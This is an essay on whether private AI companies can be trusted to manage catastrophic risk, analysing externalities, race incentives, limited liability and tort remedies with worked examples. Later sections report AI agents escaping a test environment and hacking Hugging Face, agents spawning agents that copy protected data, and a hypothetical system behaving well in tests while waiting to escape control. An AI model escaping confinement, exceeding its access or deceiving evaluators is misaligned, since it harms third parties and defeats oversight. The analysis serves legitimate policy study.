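# Externalities and Race Incentives as the Case Against Private Firms Stewarding Catastrophic AI Risk

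## The argument and the terms it uses

One of the main disputes in AI governance, the study of how societies control artificial intelligence, is whether the public can trust private companies to decide how much catastrophic risk the world runs from AI. A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm so large that no company could pay for it, up to human extinction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) names two broad dangers. Somebody could use an AI system to build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or people could lose control of the system itself. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and warned investors of "existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its share sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*.

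The companies that build advanced AI also make most of the decisions about how to handle its dangers, including which models to train, how long to test them, which safeguards are good enough and when to release. The steward of a dangerous technology is whoever decides in practice how to build, test and release it, so a few firms are currently the stewards of advanced AI. Critics of this arrangement claim that anyone in that position, even someone careful and honest, has reasons to run more risk than the rest of the world would accept.

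### The premises

The argument has five premises.

1. A firm bears only a small part of the harm it could cause. Its shareholders can lose their investment; other people can lose a great deal more.
2. Law and insurance do not make up the rest. A court cannot collect more than a company owns. A firm that owns less than the damages it could owe is "judgment-proof", meaning that the excess does not deter it, and a large enough disaster would exhaust its insurer too.
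3. Competition penalises care. A firm that spends three extra months on testing gives its rivals three months.
4. Voluntary promises give way. A developer can publish a safety policy, a set of rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards, and rewrite it once the rules become expensive to follow.
5. Good intentions do not survive selection. Some firms grow and others shrink according to results, whatever their owners intended, so the cautious ones end up either small or less cautious.

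The premises about harm, law and insurance rely on the economic concept of an externality, a cost of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. For example, suppose a factory empties its waste into a river. A filter would cost the owner $1 million a year and save the fishing villages downstream $5 million a year in lost catch. The owner gains nothing from the filter, so he doesn't install it. This can happen even if he wishes the villages no harm, because their losses don't appear in the factory's accounts.

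A tail risk is a harm with a low probability and a very large size. If a cracked dam above a town has a 1-in-1,000 chance of bursting in each year it is still standing (its hazard rate), the chance that it lasts thirty years is 0.999 to the 30th power, or about 97 percent. Most owners who skip the repair will therefore have a clean record and a higher profit after thirty years, even though about three in a hundred of these dams will have burst and destroyed the town below. A good record is weak evidence about a risk of this kind, but it is the evidence companies usually offer.

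A race here is competition in which being ahead brings a large gain and taking extra care slows a competitor down. Suppose three builders are putting up offices, and a single tenant will sign with whoever finishes first. Concrete needs about four weeks to reach its full strength. One builder waits only ten days and pulls ahead, and the other two see this and do the same. They finish in the same order as if all three had waited the full time, but all three buildings are weaker. Each builder would have signed an agreement to wait, but any builder who waited alone would have lost the tenant.

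Externalities and race incentives are separate problems, though critics often describe them together. An AI company with no rivals would still spend too little on protecting outsiders, because it would not bear the harm done to them. Companies whose owners fully expected to die in the disaster they caused could still hurry towards it, because each could expect a rival to go ahead if it held back. A reply to one problem may therefore leave the other unanswered. If all the AI companies merged, the race between them would end, but outsiders would be no better protected. An executive who points out that extinction would kill his own family too has a partial answer to the externality argument, but none to the race argument.

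The premises about promises and intentions are aimed at people who grant that the incentives are bad but expect decent management to resist them. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, in November 2026, Amodei wrote that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That is the company's account of itself, and it may be sincere. The fifth premise is a prediction about what happens to such a pledge, or to the company that keeps it, over the following years.

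### An early version, from inside OpenAI

People inside the AI industry have also made the argument from competitive pressure. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield set it out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) while all three worked at OpenAI.

Askell and her co-authors begin with ordinary products, where firms have decent reasons to be careful. Buyers avoid dangerous goods, courts award damages, regulators impose fines, and a company that expects to deal with them for decades will take that into account. Askell and her co-authors judge these incentives to be weaker for AI. Buyers cannot tell how safe a complex model is, and developers and regulators have trouble measuring it. Many of the harms would fall on people who never bought the product, including some not yet born. A footnote adds that if a company's losses from a catastrophe are limited to what it can pay,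 one might expect it to give too little weight to unlikely but extreme harms.

Competition adds to this problem. Suppose each rank in the race is worth more than the one below it. A company that moves money from safety work into speed raises its own expected rank and lowers everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut safety spending too. If they all do this, each ends up with roughly the rank it would have had if none had, but with a more dangerous system. The paper treats this as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off cooperating but each believes it gains by defecting.

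Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies do not race each other to the bottom on safety, when an early launch is worth so much to them. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces have made established industries pay for more of their safety failures, which raises "the bottom" to a level that people generally accept. If they are right, competition alone does not ruin safety, and the trouble with AI is that it lacks the outside constraints that other dangerous industries already have.

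People who later use the argument tend to drop the paper's caveats. The paper assumes at least a moderate advantage to moving first, but concedes that latecomers often do better because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. It treats companies as driven purely by profit in order to study a bad case, does not consider this plausible, and raises the concern that talking about companies this way could help make it true. It recommends that developers cooperate, and does not propose taking the decisions away from them.

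Seven years later, the heads of the companies describe much the same mechanism. Amodei calls a commercial race to the bottom "very real". He also thinks a leading company can work against this by adopting good practices that recruits and customers come to expect from its rivals, which he calls the "Race to the Top". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company leading by example is also leading the race, so others copy its speed as well as its safeguards.

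NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 at a "real competitive cost", and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs hold to comparable standards. OpenAI is describing the difficulty of holding back alone, but its temporary pause also counts against any version of the argument on which competition makes restraint impossible. The version worth testing is that restraint puts a firm at enough of a disadvantage to make it rare, short or partial.

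Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also defend competition in the same statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, writing that it drives progress, gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". These are objections to ending the race by leaving only one company in the field.

### The frontier developers in December 2026

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The American ones at the centre of the dispute are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, which merged with his rocket company SpaceX and is also called SpaceXAI. Mozilla estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which come from China, were just over four months behind the leading closed American models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

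Google and Meta can draw on the profits of their advertising businesses. The other firms depend heavily on investors. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record, and SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Amazon owns nearly 15 percent of Anthropic, and Google, a direct rival, owns about 13 percent, as Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reported. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March and was raising more in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

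Anthropic has made large bets on growth. It has about $895 billion in commitments for computing capacity and infrastructure, about $70 billion of it due within a year, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). The total is about eleven times the $81 billion in annualised revenue that Mint reports for the end of October. Anthropic can still slow down, but doing so would cost it money, and its investors know these figures.

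Binding rules are few and recent. *United States*, a survey by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, lists the American ones, all state laws. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would add independent audits and ways to suspend dangerous systems, but none has passed. Developers that sell in the European Union also fall under its AI Act.

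At the federal level, all five companies and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary 308-word text, in September. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law" in an Associated Press report on KSL.

### Three conclusions that people run together

From the five premises critics draw three different conclusions:

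- Firms will take too much risk without outside constraint.
- Firms should not be the final decision-makers on catastrophic risk.
- Some other body would do better.

The claim that firms will take too much risk follows most directly. Askell and colleagues offer a usable standard for judging this, the level of risk that most people would consider tolerable given how severe the harm would be. Some company heads now accept much of the claim. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single defecting company is enough to endanger the public.

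Such an admission may carry less weight than it first appears to. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", with fixed costs that big labs can absorb but smaller developers cannot, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many of the safety views are "very genuinely held", but that cheaper rivals leave the big labs commercially exposed. If rules would also protect the companies that ask for them, the request is weaker evidence of danger. The companies' self-interest doesn't make any premise of the argument false, though.

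The claim that firms should not have the final say needs a further argument. If a government taxed the factory for every ton of waste, at a rate equal to the damage downstream, the owner would have good reason to fit the filter but would still be the one deciding. Excessive risk alone is therefore a reason to change the price of risk, as liability and insurance attempt to do. To conclude that somebody else must decide, critics need either the premise that no price can work, because the harm exceeds anything a firm could pay, or a separate argument about legitimacy. Graham Steele, a former assistant secretary at the US Treasury, made the second kind of argument to the Associated Press. He asked whether the companies are "the right ones" to take decisions with such broad social and political consequences, a question that would apply even if their judgement of risk were excellent.

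Private firms could still build AI without having the final say over it. Aircraft makers design and build aircraft, and a regulator decides whether they may carry passengers. Amodei proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models and the government could block both releases and internal training. OpenAI also wants constraints, but its statement has the labs agree on shared capability limits among themselves, with no specific role for governments, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out.

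Even if all five premises are true, they don't show that a federal agency, an international organisation or a consortium of labs would do better than private firms. Askell and colleagues give reasons for doubt: regulators also struggle to assess how risky a system is, badly designed rules can increase the danger, and companies can move abroad. Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the White House accord "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026). Someone can think that firms take too much risk and still expect officials to take more, or to stop the wrong things.

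Evidence about the other body would have to cover what it knows, how fast it can act, whether it faces any consequences for being wrong, and what its own incentives are, since governments also race each other. President Trump has said that the AI industry's unbridled development is key to beating China, according to an Associated Press report on KSL. An official who believes that has the same reason to hurry as the three builders.

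## Why a firm pays for only part of the harm it can cause

Whoever ought to have the final say, the case against private firms starts with a firm that has no rivals at all. How much would it choose to spend on preventing a disaster? Economists who study accident law have a standard model for this. Let x be what the firm spends on safety, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and H the harm if the accident happens. The cost to society is the safety spending plus the expected harm:

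x + p(x)H

The best x minimizes this sum, which means spending more until the last dollar lowers the expected harm by only a dollar.

A firm with assets A cannot lose more than A, however much harm it does. If the courts make it pay everything they can, it will choose x to minimise a different sum:

x + p(x) min(H, A)

Here min(H, A) is the smaller of the harm, H, and the firm's assets, A. If the firm can pay for the whole harm, the two sums are equal and it buys the right amount of safety. If the harm is larger than its assets, the firm counts the damage only up to A and buys too little safety.

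The usual reference for this judgment-proof result is Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), which credits a 1983 article by Summers with the basic point. In Shavell's simplest illustration, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that would make him liable for $30,000. He also shows that a firm whose assets are low enough takes no care at all, and that above that level care rises with assets. Limited assets can also distort a firm's choice of activity. An electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, when it would have built something else if it had expected to pay for all the damage.

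### A worked example

Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion and one of its systems has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. Safety work costing $10 billion would cut that chance to 0.5 percent. This would reduce the expected harm to society by $25 billion, so the work is worth doing. But the firm can lose only the $1 trillion it is worth, so the work would reduce its own expected loss by just $5 billion. Since that is less than the work costs, the firm does not do it.

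The firm would need to be worth $2 trillion for the work to pay for itself. If the harm were $50 trillion, the work would be worth $250 billion to society but still only $5 billion to the firm, because it can lose at most $1 trillion.

The break-even size depends on the form of liability. The example assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law demands. A firm that did the $10 billion of work would then owe nothing after a disaster, and one that skipped it would face a 1 percent chance of losing everything. For a $1 trillion company, that is an expected loss of $10 billion, so the break-even size falls from $2 trillion to $1 trillion. Shavell proves more generally that under negligence, firms start taking proper care while their assets are still smaller than the harm.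 But a court has to know what proper care is, which is hard to say for a technology that changes every few months. A careful firm also pays nothing for the risk that remains, so it has no reason to consider whether it should carry on the activity at all.

Each further step in safety work usually reduces risk by less than the one before. Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, works through such a case, starting from a remark by Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy. Ball says a $5 trillion cyberattack would leave a developer worth $800 billion far past insolvency, so the developer has "little incentive" to prevent one. Baker thinks Ball overstates the problem. He assumes the attack has a 1-in-10,000 chance and caps the firm's loss at $400 billion, so prevention is worth $500 million to society and $40 million to the firm. With diminishing returns, the firm spends $13.3 million on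 prevention, while the best amount for society is $35.2 million.

A firm that counts only 8 percent of the harm still spends 38 percent of what society would choose. On Baker's curve, though, it leaves 12.5 times as much risk as society would choose, because the harm is 12.5 times the firm's capped loss. His cap is probably too low, since the owners of a bankrupt firm lose all $800 billion. Correcting it doubles the firm's stake to $80 million, still less than a sixth of society's.

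### Why the gains do not share the cap

Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, because limited liability prevents creditors from pursuing them for the rest, but their gains are not capped. Suppose the $1 trillion company can release a system with a 98% chance of adding $100 billion to its value and a 2% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm and ruining the company. The shareholders' expected gain is $98 billion and their expected loss is $20 billion, so they should want the release. But the expected harm is $100 billion, so the release has an expected net loss of $2 billion for society as a whole. If the company had already lost most of its value and was worth only $50 billion, its shareholders would like the gamble even more, because their expected loss would be only $1 billion.

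Defenders of the companies can fairly object that the benefits of AI spill over too. If customers got $50 billion more in value from the system than they paid for it, the release in this example would be worth making after all. But this affects only whether to release the system, not whether to do the $10 billion of safety work, which lowers the chance of harm without changing the benefits. If the work delays the release, customers lose some value, and that loss should be added to x along with the money.

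Customers also discipline firms to some extent, which the model leaves out. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market forces reinforce the law for small risks and for accidents that hurt a product's own buyers, who can shop elsewhere. He expects the worst gaps where a catastrophe harms people who aren't customers, and adds that the prospect of a government bailout can further reduce a firm's possible losses. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a stake in the topic.

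### Texas oil wells

If the model is right, a firm that becomes liable for more of the harm it does should take more care, and the effect should be largest for firms with the fewest assets. This can be tested in other industries.

Texas ran something close to this experiment on its oil and gas producers. A dry well can leak methane and contaminate groundwater if nobody plugs it, and a producer that goes bankrupt leaves that job to others. In June 2001 the state passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond, in effect private insurance for damage beyond what it could pay itself. The rule applied to each producer when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003, in a month the regulator had assigned. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could therefore compare bonded and unbonded producers in the same month without the risk that more careful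 producers had chosen to get bonded early.

Boomhower's online appendix follows producers that were already active before 1997. Among the smallest fifth, 28 percent left the industry in the year of the rule, up from about 17 percent the year before. The rate barely changed among the largest fifth. Output at the smallest 80 percent of firms fell by about 5 percent. Departing firms left behind 65 percent fewer abandoned wells per lease, and the smaller ones left 76 percent fewer. Violations of water-protection rules fell by 25 percent overall and by 33 percent among smaller firms. Blowouts (uncontrolled eruptions from a well) fell by 69 percent per working rig, or by 51 percent when Boomhower uses Louisiana as the comparison.

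Most of the lost production went to larger firms with better environmental records. Some of the improvement therefore came from careless firms leaving rather than becoming careful, but the model predicts both effects. The producers were tiny compared with AI companies, and four in five took in roughly $1 million a year or less. But the comparison depends on a firm's size relative to the harm it could do, and a $1 trillion company is also small relative to a $5 trillion disaster. Insurers also had drilling records they could use to price the Texas bonds, while there is no record of AI catastrophes.

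The rule reduced the problem but did not end it. In May 2025, nearly 8,900 inactive Texas wells had no established owner because the company was bankrupt or no longer existed, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). ProPublica and Capital & Main estimate that the money producers and states have set aside in 15 states covers less than 2 percent of a projected $151.3 billion cleanup cost.

An oil or gas well can also be sold to an owner with less to lose. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. About 8 percent changed owners in a typical year, and low-value wells tended to go to smaller companies. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) reports that idle wells that had changed owners were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five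 years later. Some of these sales may be efficient, because a small firm with low costs can keep an old well producing for longer. But the lower plugging rate suggests that sellers were also passing the cost of plugging to buyers who might never pay it.

### Parent companies and their subsidiaries

A company can get much the same protection without selling anything by putting the risky work in a subsidiary, because a parent company is usually not liable for a subsidiary's debts. American toxic waste law made a partial exception, but courts disagreed about its scope. Some held a parent responsible for cleaning up after an insolvent subsidiary if the parent merely had the ability to control it. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had directly run the polluting facility.

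That ruling gave new protection to parents in the strict regions and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the difference to study 6,953 parent companies. They compared plants in the two kinds of region that had the same parent, and plants that used the same chemicals. Over the next five years, the newly protected plants put 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They also made 15 to 17 percent fewer of the changes to equipment and processes that reduce pollution. Akey and Appel found no detectable change in output or employment.

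Of these studies, this one fits the care model most closely, because the firms kept producing as much as before but took less care. The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries that were less able to pay, and in parents that already had environmental liabilities or were close to financial distress. The 5 to 9 percent rise is modest. It would have been much larger if liability were the only thing restraining polluters, so companies evidently had other reasons to control most of their waste. The Strategic Management Society describes a later study in which each extra layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with 39 percent more toxic emissions, but that is only a correlation.

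The same logic suggests that who owns an AI lab affects how careful it has reason to be. Google and Meta can lose large advertising businesses as well as their AI work, so they have more reason to be careful than a smaller stand-alone company with the same system. That difference would shrink if they moved the dangerous work into a separate company with few assets and the law limited liability to that company.

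### DuPont

Even a firm rich enough to pay for the harm it causes can find that harm profitable. DuPont used a toxic chemical called PFOA, or C8, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia, and emitted it for six decades. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2017) used internal company documents disclosed in lawsuits and concluded that the pollution was a rational decision. At reasonable odds of being caught, polluting was better for shareholders, even if preventing it would have cost less than the damage to people's health.

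Shapira and Zingales attribute much of this to delay. A company that emits a chemical today may not pay for the harm for decades, so the cost has little effect on its decision now. At a discount rate of 7 percent, $1 billion due in thirty years is worth about $131 million today. An even chance of escaping detection halves that to about $66 million. DuPont also controlled most of the information about what it was doing.

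The DuPont case shows that the problem is not limited to firms near bankruptcy. But it is a single case, chosen because deterrence had failed, so it cannot show how often companies behave this way. A sudden AI catastrophe would be much harder to hide than a chemical in the water, and the firm would face the cost at once. The case is more relevant to slower harms, and to the period before a catastrophe, when a lab may be the only one that knows about a worrying test result.

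### Developers who would die too

A common reply is that AI developers already have the best possible reason to be careful. If they lose control of a system and it kills everyone, they die too, whereas a factory owner who lives upstream escapes his own pollution.

Many of these disasters would not reach the developers themselves. The heads of an AI company would survive a $5 trillion cyberattack and, if their investments were diversified, would keep most of their wealth. The reply that developers have their own lives and fortunes at stake applies only to risks that would reach them, and even then their personal stake closes less of the gap between the firm's losses and society's than one might expect.

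Suppose a founder's fortune is a 2 percent stake in a $1 trillion company, worth $20 billion. Skipping a year of safety work would raise the company's value by a tenth and his fortune by $2 billion if nothing went wrong, but it would also increase the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. If he thought only about money, he would accept an increase of up to about 1 in 11. If he also valued his own life at $100 billion, five times his fortune, he would accept up to about 1 in 61.

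If each of the world's 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, and launching a year earlier is worth $2 trillion to the world, a thousand times what the founder gains, then the largest risk the world should accept is about 1 in 40,000. The founder's wish to live makes him between five and six times more careful, but he would still accept about 650 times that risk. To accept no more risk than the world should, he would have to value his own life at about $80 trillion.

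These numbers are invented and open to dispute. A founder who cared about his children, or about strangers, would set a lower limit. One who hoped that advanced AI would cure the illness likely to kill him might set a higher one, and one who expected a rival to launch anyway would hardly feel that the risk was his to avoid. Whatever the figures, he counts his own death fully, while the other deaths fall on people who have no part in the decision. On these numbers, the reply does rule out a founder knowingly taking a 10 percent chance of extinction for $2 billion, but it leaves a wide range of smaller risks that would be good bets for him and terrible ones for everybody else.

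Some people who make this reply add that the real danger is ignorance. They argue that nobody can reliably predict what a new kind of AI system will do, and that a developer who knew the true risk would stop for his own sake. A tax on risk would then achieve little, and the money would be better spent on finding out what the systems do. This is a good point about remedies, but testing is part of x and also costs money. A company that would bear a fifth of the harm has only a fifth of society's reason to pay for the test. Its founder's fear of death adds little to that reason if he already believes the system is safe.

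### Investors who own a bit of everything

Another reply is that many shareholders hold small stakes in hundreds of companies. If one of those companies causes a disaster, the others suffer, so these investors bear much of the harm that the company itself would ignore.

The safety work described earlier costs $10 billion and cuts the risk of a $5 trillion disaster by half a percentage point. A pension fund that owns 5 percent of every listed company, including the AI developer, would bear $500 million of the cost and get $250 million of the benefit through its stake in the developer. If $2 trillion of the harm fell on other listed companies, the fund would get another $500 million through its stakes in those, leaving aside anything they could recover in damages. The fund would gain $250 million overall, so it should want the work done. In principle, then, widely spread ownership could close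 the gap for damage to businesses.

A fund that owns a slice of the whole economy can make an AI firm account for wider harm only if it controls the firm, and often it doesn't. Amazon and Google, which hold large stakes in Anthropic, are not such funds, and Google competes with Anthropic. The fund's portfolio would also miss most of the harm of a catastrophe, because the deaths of people who own no shares would affect it only through the loss of workers and customers. The fund would also gain from faster AI through its shares in chipmakers, cloud providers and every company that hopes to cut its costs, so its wider interests don't all favour caution.

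Akey and Appel found that pollution increased particularly strongly after the *Bestfoods* ruling at plants with listed parents, the opposite of what we would expect if diversified shareholders were restraining companies. They suggest that pay may explain this, since listed companies rely more on shares and options, and the increase came from firms whose executives stood to gain most from volatile share prices. The evidence is indirect because they did not measure how diversified the owners were. But if pay is the explanation, the investors who were expected to object to the risk owned companies that rewarded managers for taking it.

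## Whether liability law can make firms pay for catastrophic risk

Perhaps a court can make a firm count the harm it does to outsiders when its shareholders and founders do not. Suppose a judge orders the factory owner to pay the fishing villages the $5 million a year they lose. He will buy the $1 million filter without an inspector telling him to, or use a cheaper way to keep the river clean if he knows one, whereas a regulator would have to know which filter to require.

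In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that liability deals directly with the main problem of frontier AI, which is that developers put risks on other people. Tort law lets people sue those who have harmed them. Weil was answering three writers who thought it should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrived.

Liability has an advantage when a technology changes every few months. A rule that names particular safeguards goes out of date, while a firm that expects to pay for harm has a reason to keep looking for better ones and to ask whether it should build the system at all. Economists can prove that firms facing liability take the right amount of care, but as Trout points out, the proof assumes that firms are perfectly informed and that courts apply the full force of the law. The proof is therefore of little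 use when a claimant cannot win, or wins against a bankrupt company.

### What a claimant has to prove

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed computing environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has acknowledged the breach and called it a "warning shot". The direct damage seems to have been small, but the case is a good test of where a legal claim against an AI developer is easy and where it is hard.

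Most accident claims are for negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused damage by that failure.

Duty is the easiest of these to establish when someone is physically hurt, because American law generally requires reasonable care from anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm. Many courts are much less willing to allow claims for purely financial losses from people who had no dealings with the defendant. If a cyberattack shut down a hospital's equipment, an injured patient could rely on the ordinary duty, but a shop that lost a week's sales in the attack might recover nothing. Much of the harm in a $5 trillion cyberattack would be purely financial, like the shop's.

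To prove carelessness, a claimant usually has to name a precaution the defendant should have taken. This looks feasible for the July breach. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed weeks of signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles the company out over a challenge that every major lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That would not be a complete defence. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held a tugboat owner liable for not carrying radios even though this was not yet the general custom.

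Negligence is much harder to prove if a system defeats every safeguard that anyone knows how to build. The claimant then can't point to a precaution the firm failed to take, and so loses, even though the firm chose to build the system. This is why Weil counts the need to prove negligence as one of the two main faults of current law.

The problems with proving causation depend on who did the harm. Suppose a terrorist uses a model to help design a pathogen. A third party's deliberate crime can break the chain of causation, unless the defendant should have foreseen it. Developers test their models for this kind of misuse and publish the results, so they could hardly argue that it was unforeseeable. Plaintiffs would find it harder to show that the terrorist would have failed without the model, since he also had textbooks and a search engine.

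When an autonomous agent causes harm, there may be no human wrongdoer. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, give the example of a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches other agents, which copy large amounts of protected data. Nobody can sue the agents, because the law treats them as property, and neither the user nor the developer chose the copying. Mukherjee and Chang argue that autonomy therefore shields the people involved by obscuring what they intended and could have foreseen.

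California has removed part of that shield. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". But the defendant can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes, so a claimant still has to show that the firm should have expected something of the kind. This is easier to show once a similar harm has happened. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that people will regard intrusions by AI agents as foreseeable after July. The rule works well for harms that recur, but a catastrophe may happen only once, and a new kind of disaster is hardest to sue over the first time it happens.

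Most of the evidence is also in the company's hands. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. When the state sued, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control over its agents but had told investigators of more than 80, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI says it has been open and has published detailed technical and independent reports. An ordinary claimant has no investigators and could demand the documents only after getting a lawsuit past its early stages.

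Strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness. Courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and remain risky however carefully people do them. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. A developer would probably answer that AI is not uncommon, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. The claimant could reply that only a handful of companies train frontier models. The developer would then have to argue that reasonable care makes its technology safe, though some of these companies have said publicly for years that nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. Even if the claimant won that argument, they would still have to prove causation.

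Product liability holds sellers responsible for defective products. In many American states, a claimant alleging a defective design must show that a reasonable alternative design existed, so claimants again face the problem of naming a precaution. The doctrine also developed around physical objects, though courts have begun to extend it. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide. Florida's attorney general included strict liability among ten counts in a June 2026 lawsuit over ChatGPT, according to PPC Land (2026). But product liability would not help much with the July breach, because the agents ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI had not sold to anyone.

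### Weil's proposal to charge for the catastrophe early

A claimant who overcame all of this would still face the judgment-proof problem, because no court can collect $5 trillion from a company worth $1 trillion. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes collecting the money before the catastrophe, through punitive damages against firms that have had smaller accidents. Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, normally to punish especially bad behaviour. Weil would use them to charge the firm for the uninsurable disaster that the same conduct could have caused.

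Let q be the chance that a firm's conduct leads to an accident it can pay for, r the chance that it leads to a catastrophe, and U the part of the catastrophic harm that the firm could never pay. The extra award for the smaller accident is then

D = rU / q

The firm expects to pay D with probability q, and qD equals rU, the expected harm that would otherwise cost it nothing.

The $1 trillion company in the earlier example has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. It cannot pay $4 trillion of that harm, so rU is 1 percent of $4 trillion, or $40 billion. Suppose the same conduct also has a 20 percent chance of causing an accident with $200 million of damage, and that the two never happen together. The extra award is $40 billion divided by 0.2, or $200 billion. The company can halve both chances by spending $10 billion on safety.

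| Expected loss | Without the safety work | With it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the company, ordinary damages | $10.04 billion | $5.02 billion | $5.02 billion |
| To the company, Weil's damages added | $50.04 billion | $25.02 billion | $25.02 billion |
| To society | $50.04 billion | $25.02 billion | $25.02 billion |

With ordinary damages, the work saves the company about half of what it costs, so the company doesn't do it. The extra award raises the company's expected loss to match society's, which makes the work clearly worth doing.

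The result depends on smaller accidents that people can sue over. If the smaller accident had less than a 4 percent chance, the award would have to exceed the company's entire $1 trillion. A system that behaved well in every test because it was waiting for a chance to escape human control might cause no small accidents, in which case the company would never pay.

Larger catastrophes also require larger awards. For $50 trillion of harm, the award would have to be $2.45 trillion, which the company doesn't have. Human extinction, at $10 million a life, would cost $80,000 trillion. Even an award that took everything the company owned could then charge for an extinction risk of at most 1 in 400,000, and any risk above that would cost the company nothing extra. So the proposal would let liability cover more disasters, perhaps many more, but not the worst ones.

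A jury would also have to estimate r, on which experts disagree enormously. If one expert says 1 in 100 and another says 1 in 10,000, the award could be $200 billion or $2 billion, depending on which one the jury believes. A rough figure could still do some good, because in the example any award above about $50 billion, a quarter of the correct figure, would make the safety work financially worthwhile. But an award that was far too high could stop a company from releasing something useful.

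The objection Weil takes most seriously is that firms might prevent the smaller accidents that serve as warnings without making the catastrophe less likely. Suppose the company spends $1 billion on monitoring that halves the chance of the smaller accident and does nothing about the catastrophe. If each accident costs the company $200 billion, the monitoring saves it an expected $20 billion but saves the public only $20 million. In a reply under his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that this is a danger. He would allow the extra damages only where the most cost-effective way of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. That condition seems right to me in principle, but it requires the jury to estimate a second quantity that nobody has measured.

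The prospect of a $200 billion award would also give a firm a strong reason to hide an accident. Much of the public evidence about the July breach comes from OpenAI's own technical report, and a company that expected such disclosures to cost it a fifth of its value might publish less. California's requirement that large developers report serious incidents would help if the state could detect violations.

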